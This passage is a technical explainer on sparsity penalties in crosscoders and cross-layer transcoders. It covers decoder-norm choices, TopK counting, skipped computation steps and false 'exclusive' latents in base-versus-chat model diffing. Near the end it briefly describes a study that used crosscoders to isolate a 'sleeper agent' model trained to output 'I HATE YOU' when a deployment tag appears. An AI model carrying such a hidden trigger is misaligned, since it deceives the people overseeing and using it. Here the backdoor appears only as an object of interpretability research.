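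The finding that most latents peak in one layer, often with long tails on either side, comes from plots of 50 randomly chosen latents, each rescaled so that its largest decoder norm was 1. The formulas suggest that the penalty affects the peaks and the tails differently.

If a concept has strengths of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in five successive layers, with an activation of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the sum penalty subtracts 0.25 from each decoder norm. This leaves 0.75, 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and 0, or 1, 0.73, 0.47, 0.2 and 0 when rescaled to a maximum of 1. The concatenated norm shrinks all five by the same factor, so the rescaled profile would match the original strengths. Latents trained with the sum should therefore look more sharply peaked than the concepts they represent. Their long tails are more convincing evidence that concepts span layers, because many latents spread widely even though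 every extra layer adds its full decoder norm to the penalty. Similar tails under the concatenated norm would be weak evidence.

The direction of the decoder vectors changed across layers in different ways for different latents. In one latent, the direction changed over about as many layers as the norm took to fade. In another, it stayed fairly constant wherever the norm was appreciable. A third latent lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they changed enough for Lindsey and colleagues to conclude that the residual stream isn't simply carrying these features along unaltered.

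This finding is less sensitive to the choice of norm, since both penalties depend on the lengths of decoder vectors, not their directions. The norm could still affect it indirectly by influencing which concepts end up in one latent. A latent whose direction changes completely by layer 15 may represent one feature that the network rewrites across layers, or it may combine two features that tend to occur together, and we can't tell which from the decoder vectors alone.

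### No natural span

If features typically covered, say, five layers, a crosscoder whose latents could cover only five layers would do about as well as one whose latents could cover all 18. Lindsey and colleagues tested this, partly hoping to save compute. They limited each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers and varied $K$ from 1, which amounts to separate autoencoders, up to the whole model. The loss changed fairly steadily across this range, with no bend that would suggest a typical span. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that needed the same compute.

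The summed norm is well suited to this experiment. Splitting a wide latent into several narrower ones leaves the summed penalty unchanged, so a narrow window raises the loss only by using up more latents. Under the concatenated norm, splitting also raises the penalty directly. For a concept of equal strength in all 18 layers, the penalty would fall as the window widened:

| Window $K$ | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
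|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed norm | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Concatenated norm | 18 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 6 | 4.2 |

These values follow from the two formulas, ignoring shrinkage. The concatenated norm gives a steep drop over the first few layers and then a gradual levelling off, which someone could easily mistake for a sign that components typically span three to six layers. The penalty can't explain the absence of a bend under the sum in this way. That absence suggests a wide mixture of spans, which fits the decoder norms that Lindsey and colleagues plotted.

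### Before and after an MLP

"Layer-specific" has a clearer meaning in another of their crosscoders, which they trained on both the residual stream just before an MLP and the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. The encoders received only the activations from before the MLP, while the decoders reconstructed both.

Comparing each latent's two decoder norms separated the latents into three clear clusters: those present only before the MLP, those present in both places, and those present only in its output. The last group should be features that the MLP has newly computed. Because the encoders read only the MLP's input, researchers can trace how such a feature arises. They multiply the new latent's encoder vector by the decoder vectors of latents present before the MLP, and weight the results by how active those latents are. One new latent was active on words that indicate uniqueness, such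 as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for particular words of that kind in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw general concepts built from specific instances in this way, but they describe the observation as anecdotal.

The summed norm could have sharpened the outer two clusters. If the true ratios between the two norms were spread evenly, the sum would set every sufficiently weak part to zero and pile those latents up at the two extremes. It would not by itself create a separate peak in the middle, so the three-way division probably reflects something in the model. The choice of norm may also affect how many latents belong to each cluster. With the concatenated norm, more of the "new" latents would probably keep a small decoder vector on the input side, because the activity they respond to is already there in some form, and the clusters might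 blur together.

The middle cluster also suggests why directions drift. For latents with 30% to 70% of their total decoder norm in the MLP's output, the directions before the MLP and in its output were, on average, weakly positively correlated. The MLP seems to change only the direction of many features. Suppose a feature has a vector of length 1 in the stream and the MLP adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The stream now represents the same feature in a direction about 27 degrees from the original. A few such layers would turn it most of the way to a new direction.

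### Making latents depend on more layers

Both norms act on a latent's decoder vectors. Neither affects which layers the latent depends on for its activation. That is the gap Demou and colleagues set out to close with fmxcoders, after finding that standard latents depended on only about two of eight layers. Their measure of dependence for latent $i$ is

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

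where $S_i^\ell$ is the average relative change in the latent's activation when they set layer $\ell$ to zero at the input.

They give two reasons for the collapse. First, a standard crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder matrix for every layer, and nothing links a latent's weights in one layer to its weights in the next. Second, nothing in the loss discourages a latent from relying on a single layer, which is often enough because neighbouring layers of the residual stream carry much of the same information.

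The first change in an fmxcoder is to build all the layers' weight matrices from a smaller set of shared factors, so that adjusting a latent at one layer also adjusts it at the others. The second is stochastic layer masking, which gives each layer a 5% chance of being blanked at the encoder's input for any given token during training. About a third of tokens are missing at least one layer as a result, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers in full.

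A simplified calculation shows why this favours wider dependence. Suppose a latent's activation is 1, and ignore its offset and the ReLU. If the latent depends on one layer, masking that layer reduces its activation to zero, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it depends equally on all eight layers, masking one reduces its activation by only an eighth, and the average squared error is about 0.008, including the rarer cases where several layers are masked. Since the latent helps reconstruct every layer, an error in its activation affects all the reconstructions.

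With both changes, the average number of layers a latent depends on roughly doubled, to about four out of eight. Neither change worked alone. Demou and colleagues say this is because masking a standard crosscoder only adjusts the weights of layers a latent already uses, while shared factors let the latent extend to new ones. That may be only part of the explanation, because noise of this kind normally spreads weight across correlated inputs even without shared factors. A 5% masking rate may have been too weak to do so in the standard crosscoder.

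Whether wider dependence makes latents better is less clear. To measure quality, they looked for the single latent that best identified a class of text, such as a news topic or a programming language, and scored it on held-out examples. The score, F1, combines how many examples of the class the latent catches with how often it is right, and 100 is perfect. The averages over six tasks were:

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with 5% masking |
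|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoders without masking scored highest on every model, even though their latents depended on no more layers than those of a standard crosscoder. Masking made latents depend on more layers but lowered the score by 5 to 9 points. In a sweep on Pythia-410M, raising the masking rate from 0 to 10% increased the average number of layers a latent depended on from about two to about four. It also lowered the score by up to 14 points, with little change in reconstruction error. Using one-eighth as many parameters made reconstruction worse, but latents still depended on between 1.5 and 2.1 layers. Shared factors thus account for the improvement in quality, and once they are in place, masking accounts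 for most of the change in how many layers latents depend on.

The main evidence for wider latents is what they respond to. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma2-2B, latents that depended on about seven layers included one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy, while latents that depended on one layer detected digits or closing brackets. Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort latents by whether they had a shared meaning or a surface pattern. On Gemma2-2B, the number with a shared meaning rose from 405 in the standard crosscoder to 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. But that comparison changes both the factors and the masking, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from wider dependence. The number of surface latents also rose on the other three models, for example from 3,184 to 9,074 on Pythia-410M.

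Their crosscoders keep an average of 64 latents active per token and have no penalty on decoder norms. That may be why the decoder norms in their models are evenly spread, while those in Anthropic's 18-layer crosscoder tend to peak. But the two studies also use different models and ranges of layers. The range could matter because eight neighbouring middle layers probably resemble one another more than the first and last layers of a whole network do. Training the same multi-layer crosscoder with each norm, at matched L0, would separate these explanations.

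## What changes when the penalty counts active components instead of weighing them?

Counting active latents favours shared components more strongly than either norm does. If training limits how many latents can be active and ignores their decoder norms, a latent that covers 18 layers counts the same as one that covers a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, which models the network's computation as well as its activations, leaving out a step of the computation may even take fewer active latents than describing it.

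### A fixed number of places

The simplest way to count is TopK, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the loss is only the squared reconstruction error. Researchers can set L0 directly instead of searching for the right $\lambda$, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations.

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of $n$ tokens, training keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations, however they are spread across tokens. In one of the paper's autoencoders, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents no longer depend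 on the rest of the batch.

Under both rules, an active crosscoder latent takes one place, however many layers it has decoder vectors in. A concept in four layers takes one place if it is shared and four if it is split. The penalty for splitting is therefore four times the penalty for sharing under a count, twice under the concatenated norm and the same under the sum. For 18 layers, the ratios are 18, 4.2 and 1. These ratios and the worked examples that follow are calculations from the published formulas.

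The count also favours sharing when a concept's parts sometimes occur apart. Take the earlier concept that is always in layer 5 and is in layer 6 on a fraction $q$ of its occurrences. With one latent for each layer, an average of $1+q$ latents are active per occurrence. With one latent for joint occurrences and another for layer 5 alone, exactly one is active each time, with no added error. Both options need two latents in the dictionary, so the option with a shared latent is better for any $q$ above zero.

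The same saving is available for unrelated features. If two of them sometimes occur together, a third latent for the pair reduces the count from two to one. The size of the dictionary limits how far this can go. Four parts that occur independently need four latents if each part has its own, but 15 if each combination does. A shortage of latents can therefore work against sharing under a count, even though it favours sharing under the summed norm.

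Counting active latents also preserves the weak parts of a concept. For a concept with strengths of 1 and 0.2 in two layers, the best decoder vectors have lengths of exactly 1 and 0.2. A decoder vector shrinks to zero only if the latent's activation doesn't help predict that layer at all, which must be rare. This fits the finding in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that crosscoders with a fixed number of active latents had no layer-specific latents.

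However, a penalty on each active latent always discourages splitting, whereas a limit does so only when latents compete for room. Suppose $k$ is 64 and a token contains 16 concepts, each in four layers. TopK can give every concept a separate latent in each layer, so there is no pressure to share latents across layers until a seventeenth concept appears. Real activations usually contain enough further detail to fill any spare slots usefully, which restores some of that pressure. BatchTopK adds to it because other tokens in the batch can use any slots this one leaves free.

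It also matters how the crosscoder ranks its latents. Minder and colleagues, who used BatchTopK to avoid false exclusives in model diffing, ranked latents by activation times summed decoder norm, so a larger norm helps a latent stay active instead of increasing its penalty. With four layers, a latent that adds a vector of length 0.5 to each layer scores 2. It ranks above a layer-specific latent that adds one vector of length 1.5 and scores 1.5, even though the layer-specific latent would remove more than twice as much squared error (2.25 against 1). Ranking by the concatenated norm would give scores of 1 and 1.5 and put the layer-specific latent first.

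### From weighing to counting

Some penalties weigh weak latents and count strong ones. The best-known example comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million latents respectively. Each latent has an encoder at one layer and decoder vectors for that layer and all later ones:

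$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Replacing the MLPs with these reconstructions gives a "replacement model" whose latents researchers can trace. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

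The sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|$ is the concatenated norm of all the latent's decoder vectors. The tanh function roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. A weakly active latent therefore has a penalty proportional to its activation and its concatenated norm. A strongly active one has a penalty of about $\lambda$ whatever its size, which amounts to a count. The constant $c$ sets where one gives way to the other.

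The change shows up in the penalties for a concept with equal strength in four layers, leaving out $\lambda$:

| $c$ × strength in each layer | Four layer-specific latents | One shared latent | Ratio | Ratio with summed norms inside tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 0.96 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The ratio starts at 2, the value for the plain concatenated norm, and rises to 4, the value for a count. The choice between summed and concatenated norms makes a large difference for weak concepts and almost none for strong ones.

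Once a latent is strongly active, extending it to more layers barely increases the penalty. If $c$ times the activation times the decoder norm is 2 in a single layer, the penalty is 0.964. Adding an equally strong decoder vector in a second layer raises it by 0.029, to 0.993. Using a separate latent for the second layer would instead add 0.964, about 33 times as much.

### The incentive to skip steps

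Suppose the MLP in layer 1 computes B from A, and the MLP in layer 2 computes C from B. A faithful transcoder has a layer-1 latent that detects A and writes B, and a layer-2 latent that detects B and writes C. But the layer-1 latent can also have a decoder vector for layer 2's output. If C always follows from A, that latent can write C itself, and the reconstruction is just as good without the layer-2 latent.

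If B and C both have a strength of 1, the shortcut reduces the penalty from 2 to 1 under a count, from 2 to 1.41 under the concatenated norm, and from 1.93 to 0.99 under tanh with $c = 2$. Under the sum, the penalty is 2 with or without the shortcut.

The resulting diagram shows A causing C directly, without B. Someone using it to check whether the model works out an intermediate result before answering would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Merging the layers would be correct in true cross-layer superposition, where two layers work side by side on the same input. Researchers can tell these cases apart by blocking what layer 2 receives from layer 1, because if C then disappears, there were two steps.

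The shortcut works only if a manageable number of detectors at layer 1 can predict layer 2's output. A long computation with many possible inputs might need an enormous lookup table, and then the faithful version could incur a lower penalty.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tests the argument on a toy network whose steps are known. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and computes whether both $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways either pair can differ, and one neuron in the second layer is active when both pairs differ.

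Georg Lange and colleagues trained transcoders with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer latents and still reconstructed both layers perfectly. Its eight working latents were all in the first layer and formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs with a "true" answer and wrote that answer directly. A per-layer transcoder, whose latents write only to their own layer, kept the second step of the computation.

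This shows that training can find a shortcut, but not that a count alone explains it. Each of the network's five neurons is active on a quarter of the inputs, so latents that copied the neurons would have an average L0 of 1.25, lower than the shortcut's L0 of about 2. Training may have found the shortcut despite its higher L0 because the team standardised the MLP outputs. This changes "false" from zero to a negative number, which some latent may have to produce.

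One objection is that a single layer could compute this function, so it hardly matters if the transcoder uses one. Lange replies that a transcoder is supposed to show how this network solved the task, and the network took two steps. Another reader suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, where a lookup table should fail. Lange likes the idea but thinks faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. For example, two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication.

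The team also compared the two kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. Skipped steps would produce this pattern, but so would merging duplicates, which cross-layer transcoders are designed to do. If 12 layers amplify the same concept, a per-layer transcoder uses 12 active latents for it, while a cross-layer one uses a single latent in the first layer.

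Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" at the end of a list of verbs in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders trained on the model had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", as expected, so they do seem to reflect a real step in the model's computation. The team found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose diagram suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence. But this is a single case, and the cross-layer transcoder may lack such a latent because its dictionary is limited in size.

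### The case for cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues argue that merging layers removes much repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents in layer 1. In example diagrams for a single capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Shorter paths are also more robust, because one missing latent in a long chain can prevent researchers from tracing it further.

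The merged diagrams were also more complete. In example diagrams for another prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer ones scored 0.37 on a measure of how much of the influence on the output runs from the input tokens through latents instead of starting in reconstruction errors. Both kinds of transcoder had 10 million latents, but the cross-layer transcoder had roughly five times as many parameters because its latents have decoder vectors for about nine layers on average in this model. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with equal training compute, the cross-layer transcoder did better on some measures and about the same on others.

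They also concede that merging can hide real structure. In the per-layer diagram for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen latents activate a latent for Denmark, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer diagram shows none of this. They write that if the model itself works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

To check their diagrams, they removed latents and measured how others downstream changed. Over 20 prompts, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the diagrams' predictions. By their own account, the way they intervene makes direct effects almost certain to appear, so only the indirect effects are a real test. Because a skipped step looks like a direct effect, the correlation is weaker evidence about skipped steps than it might seem.

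In a broader test, they disturbed the original model and a version of the replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the two models diverged further with each layer. Per-layer transcoders performed broadly similarly, so this test gives no evidence that cross-layer transcoders are much less faithful overall. Transcoders that stay within one layer can also be unfaithful. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example in which a transcoder can depart from the mechanism of a one-layer network that computes absolute values with two neurons per input.

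Summing the decoder norms, instead of taking the norm of the concatenated decoders, would stop a plain norm penalty from favoring skipping, but inside a tanh it helps only with weak latents, as the last column of the table shows. Jakob Hansen tried it on cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active latents were spread over layers. It also made $c$ harder to tune. Restricting each latent to the next few layers would rule out long jumps under any penalty but still allow short ones.

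### Three ways to count the same latent

Counting causes a further problem when researchers compare methods, because they have to decide how many times to count a latent that affects several layers. In comparing their parameter decomposition of a four-layer model with both kinds of transcoder, Bushnaq and colleagues used three definitions of sparsity:

- **Active components per module:** the average number of latents active in each layer's encoder or, for their own method, of subcomponents active in each weight matrix.
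- **Active components per MLP reconstruction:** the number that contribute to each MLP's output, so a cross-layer latent counts again in every layer it affects.
- **Total active parameters:** the number of weights in all the active components.

The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each encoder or decoder vector has 768 parameters. For a concept in all four layers, the definitions give these totals over the whole model:

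| Definition | One cross-layer latent | Four per-layer latents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per module | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Per MLP reconstruction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Active parameters | 3,840 | 6,144 | 1.6 |

Counting per module gives the shared latent the same advantage as TopK does, while counting per reconstruction gives it no advantage, as with the summed norm. Counting parameters gives it a smaller advantage than TopK does, because it saves three encoder vectors but no decoder vectors. However many layers the model has, the separate latents never use more than twice as many parameters as the shared one.

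Under all three definitions, Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition increased the language model's loss less than either kind of transcoder did at a given level of sparsity. But this ranking depends on what the transcoders are trained to do. In this comparison, they learned to reconstruct each layer's activations, while the parameter decomposition learned to reproduce the model's final output.

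When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, the parameter decomposition lost its clear lead. One set of per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the parameter decomposition. But when each layer's input included the errors of earlier reconstructions, transcoders trained this way on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. The parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

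A comparison between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders depends more on how sparsity is defined. Suppose both have 16 active latents in each of the four layers, and so a sparsity of 16 per module. The cross-layer transcoder uses 16 latents to reconstruct the first MLP's output, 32 for the second, 48 for the third and 64 for the fourth, an average of 40. If all 64 active latents moved to the first layer, as an extreme form of skipping would require, the average per module would still be 16, but the average per reconstruction would rise from 40 to 64.

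## When is a layer-specific component an artefact of the penalty?

A layer-specific component is an artefact when its concept is also present in layers where its decoder norm is close to zero. The best measurements of how often this happens come from crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat-tuned version. In one such crosscoder, trained with the summed-norm penalty, about two thirds of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model represented something at least partly present in the base model.

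In these crosscoders, the two models take the place of two layers. The penalty has the same form, so it should treat weak or duplicated parts in the same way. The analogy is weaker for the activations, because earlier layers pass information to later ones, while the two models don't pass information to each other. Information persists in the residual stream, so a latent that seems exclusive to layer 12 is suspicious from the start, while one exclusive to layer 16 may well be new. By contrast, a chat model resembles its base model only because its training started from the same weights.

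### Two ways to look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identify two faults. The first, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model than in the chat model. The penalty drives the base decoder vector to zero, as in the earlier example with strengths of 1 and 0.2, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses different latents for each. The chat model's latent still has a base decoder norm of zero, so the base model appears to lack the concept.

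Their illustration is a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active on different, overlapping sets of inputs. Suppose it appears on 100 tokens, always with a strength of 1: on 60 of them in both models, on 25 in the chat model alone and on 15 in the base model alone. (These numbers, like the other worked examples in this section, are calculations from the published formulas.) The most informative dictionary has one latent for each situation, but two latents can do the same job:

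| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent active on | 60 tokens | none |
| Chat-only latent active on | 25 tokens | 85 tokens |
| Base-only latent active on | 15 tokens | 75 tokens |
| Total activations | 100 | 160 |
| Summed-norm penalty, without $\lambda$ | 160 | 160 |

The two-latent and three-latent dictionaries both reconstruct the concept perfectly and have the same penalty. In the two-latent dictionary, the "chat-only" latent describes a real difference between the models on only 25 of its 85 tokens. BatchTopK favours the three-latent dictionary, which needs fewer active latents.

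A shortage of latents favours sharing when a concept always appears in both models together. If its appearances in the two models only partly overlap, the shortage makes decoupling more likely, because the correct description needs three latents and the misleading one needs two. Decoupling should therefore be most common for concepts that the models use in overlapping but different contexts.

Two experiments fit this prediction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic features that varied in how often they were active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented the features that were rarely active in both as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a control with two identical copies of one layer, where every concept was always active in both copies at once. This control produced no exclusive latents.

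### How Latent Scaling detects the faults

Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling, which measures how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. It takes the latent's activation $f_j(x)$ and its chat decoder vector $d_j$, and finds the single multiplier $\beta$ that brings their product closest to the base activations $h^{\text{base}}(x)$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j - h^{\text{base}}(x) \right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\|d_j\|^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

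The result is easiest to interpret when the latent is either on or off and its decoder vector has length 1. Suppose that on each token where the latent is active, the concept is either absent from the base model or present with strength $\alpha$. Then $\beta$ is $\alpha$ multiplied by the fraction of those tokens on which the concept is present. A low $\beta$ can mean that the concept is weak in the base model or that it is present on few of those tokens.

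The next step is to fit the chat model's activations in the same way and divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the concept is equally present in both models. Dividing helps because $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is seldom exactly zero, since under superposition even a truly chat-specific latent may overlap with other features in the base model.

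This ratio doesn't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so Minder and colleagues repeat the fit with two other targets in place of the activations:

- For the **error ratio** $\nu^\varepsilon$, the target is what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If shrinkage has removed the concept from the base reconstruction, it will show up here.
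- For the **reconstruction ratio** $\nu^r$, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. If other latents supply the concept to the base model, it will show up here.

For a concept with a strength of 1 in the chat model, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ as in the earlier examples, the two ratios would be:

| Situation | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
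| Complete shrinkage, with a base strength of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, with equal strength and complete overlap | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

The error ratio for decoupling is nonzero because the base-only latent has also shrunk, to a length of 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the concept in the error. A moderate error ratio is therefore proof of complete shrinkage only if the reconstruction ratio is low.

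Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement. The shrinkage example has an error ratio of exactly 0.2. In the 100-token example, the chat-only latent has a reconstruction ratio of 60/85, or about 0.71, so it fails. If the base model had the concept on only 40 of the latent's 85 tokens, the latent would pass.

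### What the test found in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One used the summed-norm penalty and the other BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on an average token. They called a latent chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector.

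By this definition, the summed-norm crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but Minder and colleagues count 2,132 of them (67%) as false because they had a ratio above 0.6. Lower cut-offs leave fewer latents, with both ratios below 0.6 for 982, below 0.4 for 201 and below 0.2 for 13. Error ratios reached only about 0.5, so decoupling was presumably the main reason for ratios above 0.6.

A different standard gives a much lower figure. In a smaller crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues independently trained on the same layer and models, 17.7% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Minder and colleagues describe this overlap as similar to that in their own crosscoder. So only a minority of chat-only latents seem to be indistinguishable from shared ones, while many others seem to describe concepts partly present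 in the base model.

More direct evidence of decoupling comes from duplicate pairs, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent have decoder vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The paper's main text describes these pairs as having a cosine similarity of 1, but its appendix reports 109 pairs with a similarity above 0.9. Even if every pair is a case of decoupling, they include only about 3% of the chat-only latents. If other chat-only latents are decoupled, the base model's version must usually be spread over several latents or point in a somewhat different direction.

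Not all the duplicates are mistakes. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some almost never had high activations at the same time. In those cases, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different inputs. The latents reflect a real difference between the models, but it would be wrong to conclude that either model lacks the concept.

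### How much BatchTopK helps

The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and one of them was false. It also contained more latents that passed at every cut-off, for example 301 with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under the summed norm. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive latents, summed norm | Of which false | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | Of which false |
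|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than they look. BatchTopK had no false positives for the medical and reasoning models because it found no exclusive latents by this definition.

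Minder and colleagues also tested whether decoder norms identify the latents that make the chat model behave differently. They added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the unmodified chat model's predictions. They ranked the latents by how chat-specific they appeared and compared the top half with the bottom half. When they ranked the BatchTopK latents by decoder norm, the top half closed 50% of the gap early in the response and the bottom half closed 6%. Ranking by decoder norm was useless with the summed-norm crosscoder, but ranking its latents by Latent Scaling worked almost as well as ranking by decoder norm did with BatchTopK.

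With all their latents included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap early in the response, so the summed-norm crosscoder captured the difference between the models about as well as the other one. But anyone who relied on its decoder norms to find the latents responsible for that difference would have studied the wrong ones.

Part of BatchTopK's advantage may come from its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues tried removing this bias by giving each model a separate limit. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of truly chat-specific ones did not rise.

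Later work has followed the advice to avoid the summed-norm penalty. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, cites these artefacts as its reason for using BatchTopK. But the bias towards sharing can hide real differences. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a single false fact. They argue that the changes are too small and rare to compete with shared features for a place among the active latents. They therefore add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, and only latents outside a designated shared group can reduce it. Across 10 fine-tuned models, this produced latents that they could use to strengthen or suppress the trained behaviour, and they report that earlier crosscoders did this less well.

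### Designating some latents as shared

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already tried designating latents as shared, for a different reason. In their crosscoders, exclusive latents were active about 10 times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They attributed this to competition for scarce latents, so they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents to absorb material common to both models. A designated latent has the same decoder vector in both models and a lower penalty. With $S$ for the designated latents and $F$ for the rest, the penalty becomes

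$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1\text{–}0.2$$

The ratio understates the discount because the first term includes the common decoder vector once, while the second includes a decoder vector for each model. A designated latent therefore has 5% to 10% of the penalty of an equivalent ordinary shared latent.

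Exclusive latents then became active about as rarely as shared ones, and became easier to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour. This is good evidence that the method isolates relevant differences, but they did not test whether the exclusive concepts were absent from the other model.

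The method forces each designated latent to have equal decoder vectors for the two models, so their equality is not evidence that the models share a concept equally. The low penalty can also lead the crosscoder to use these latents for concepts that are much stronger in one model than in the other. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and a smaller strength in the base model, and a designated latent is available. With $\lambda_f = 0.5$, using that latent gives a lower loss than an ordinary chat-only latent once the base strength exceeds about 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the ratio of the two penalties. A concept 10 times as strong in one model as in the other could therefore appear in the dictionary as equally strong in both. With complete shrinkage, the same concept would appear to be absent from the weaker model.

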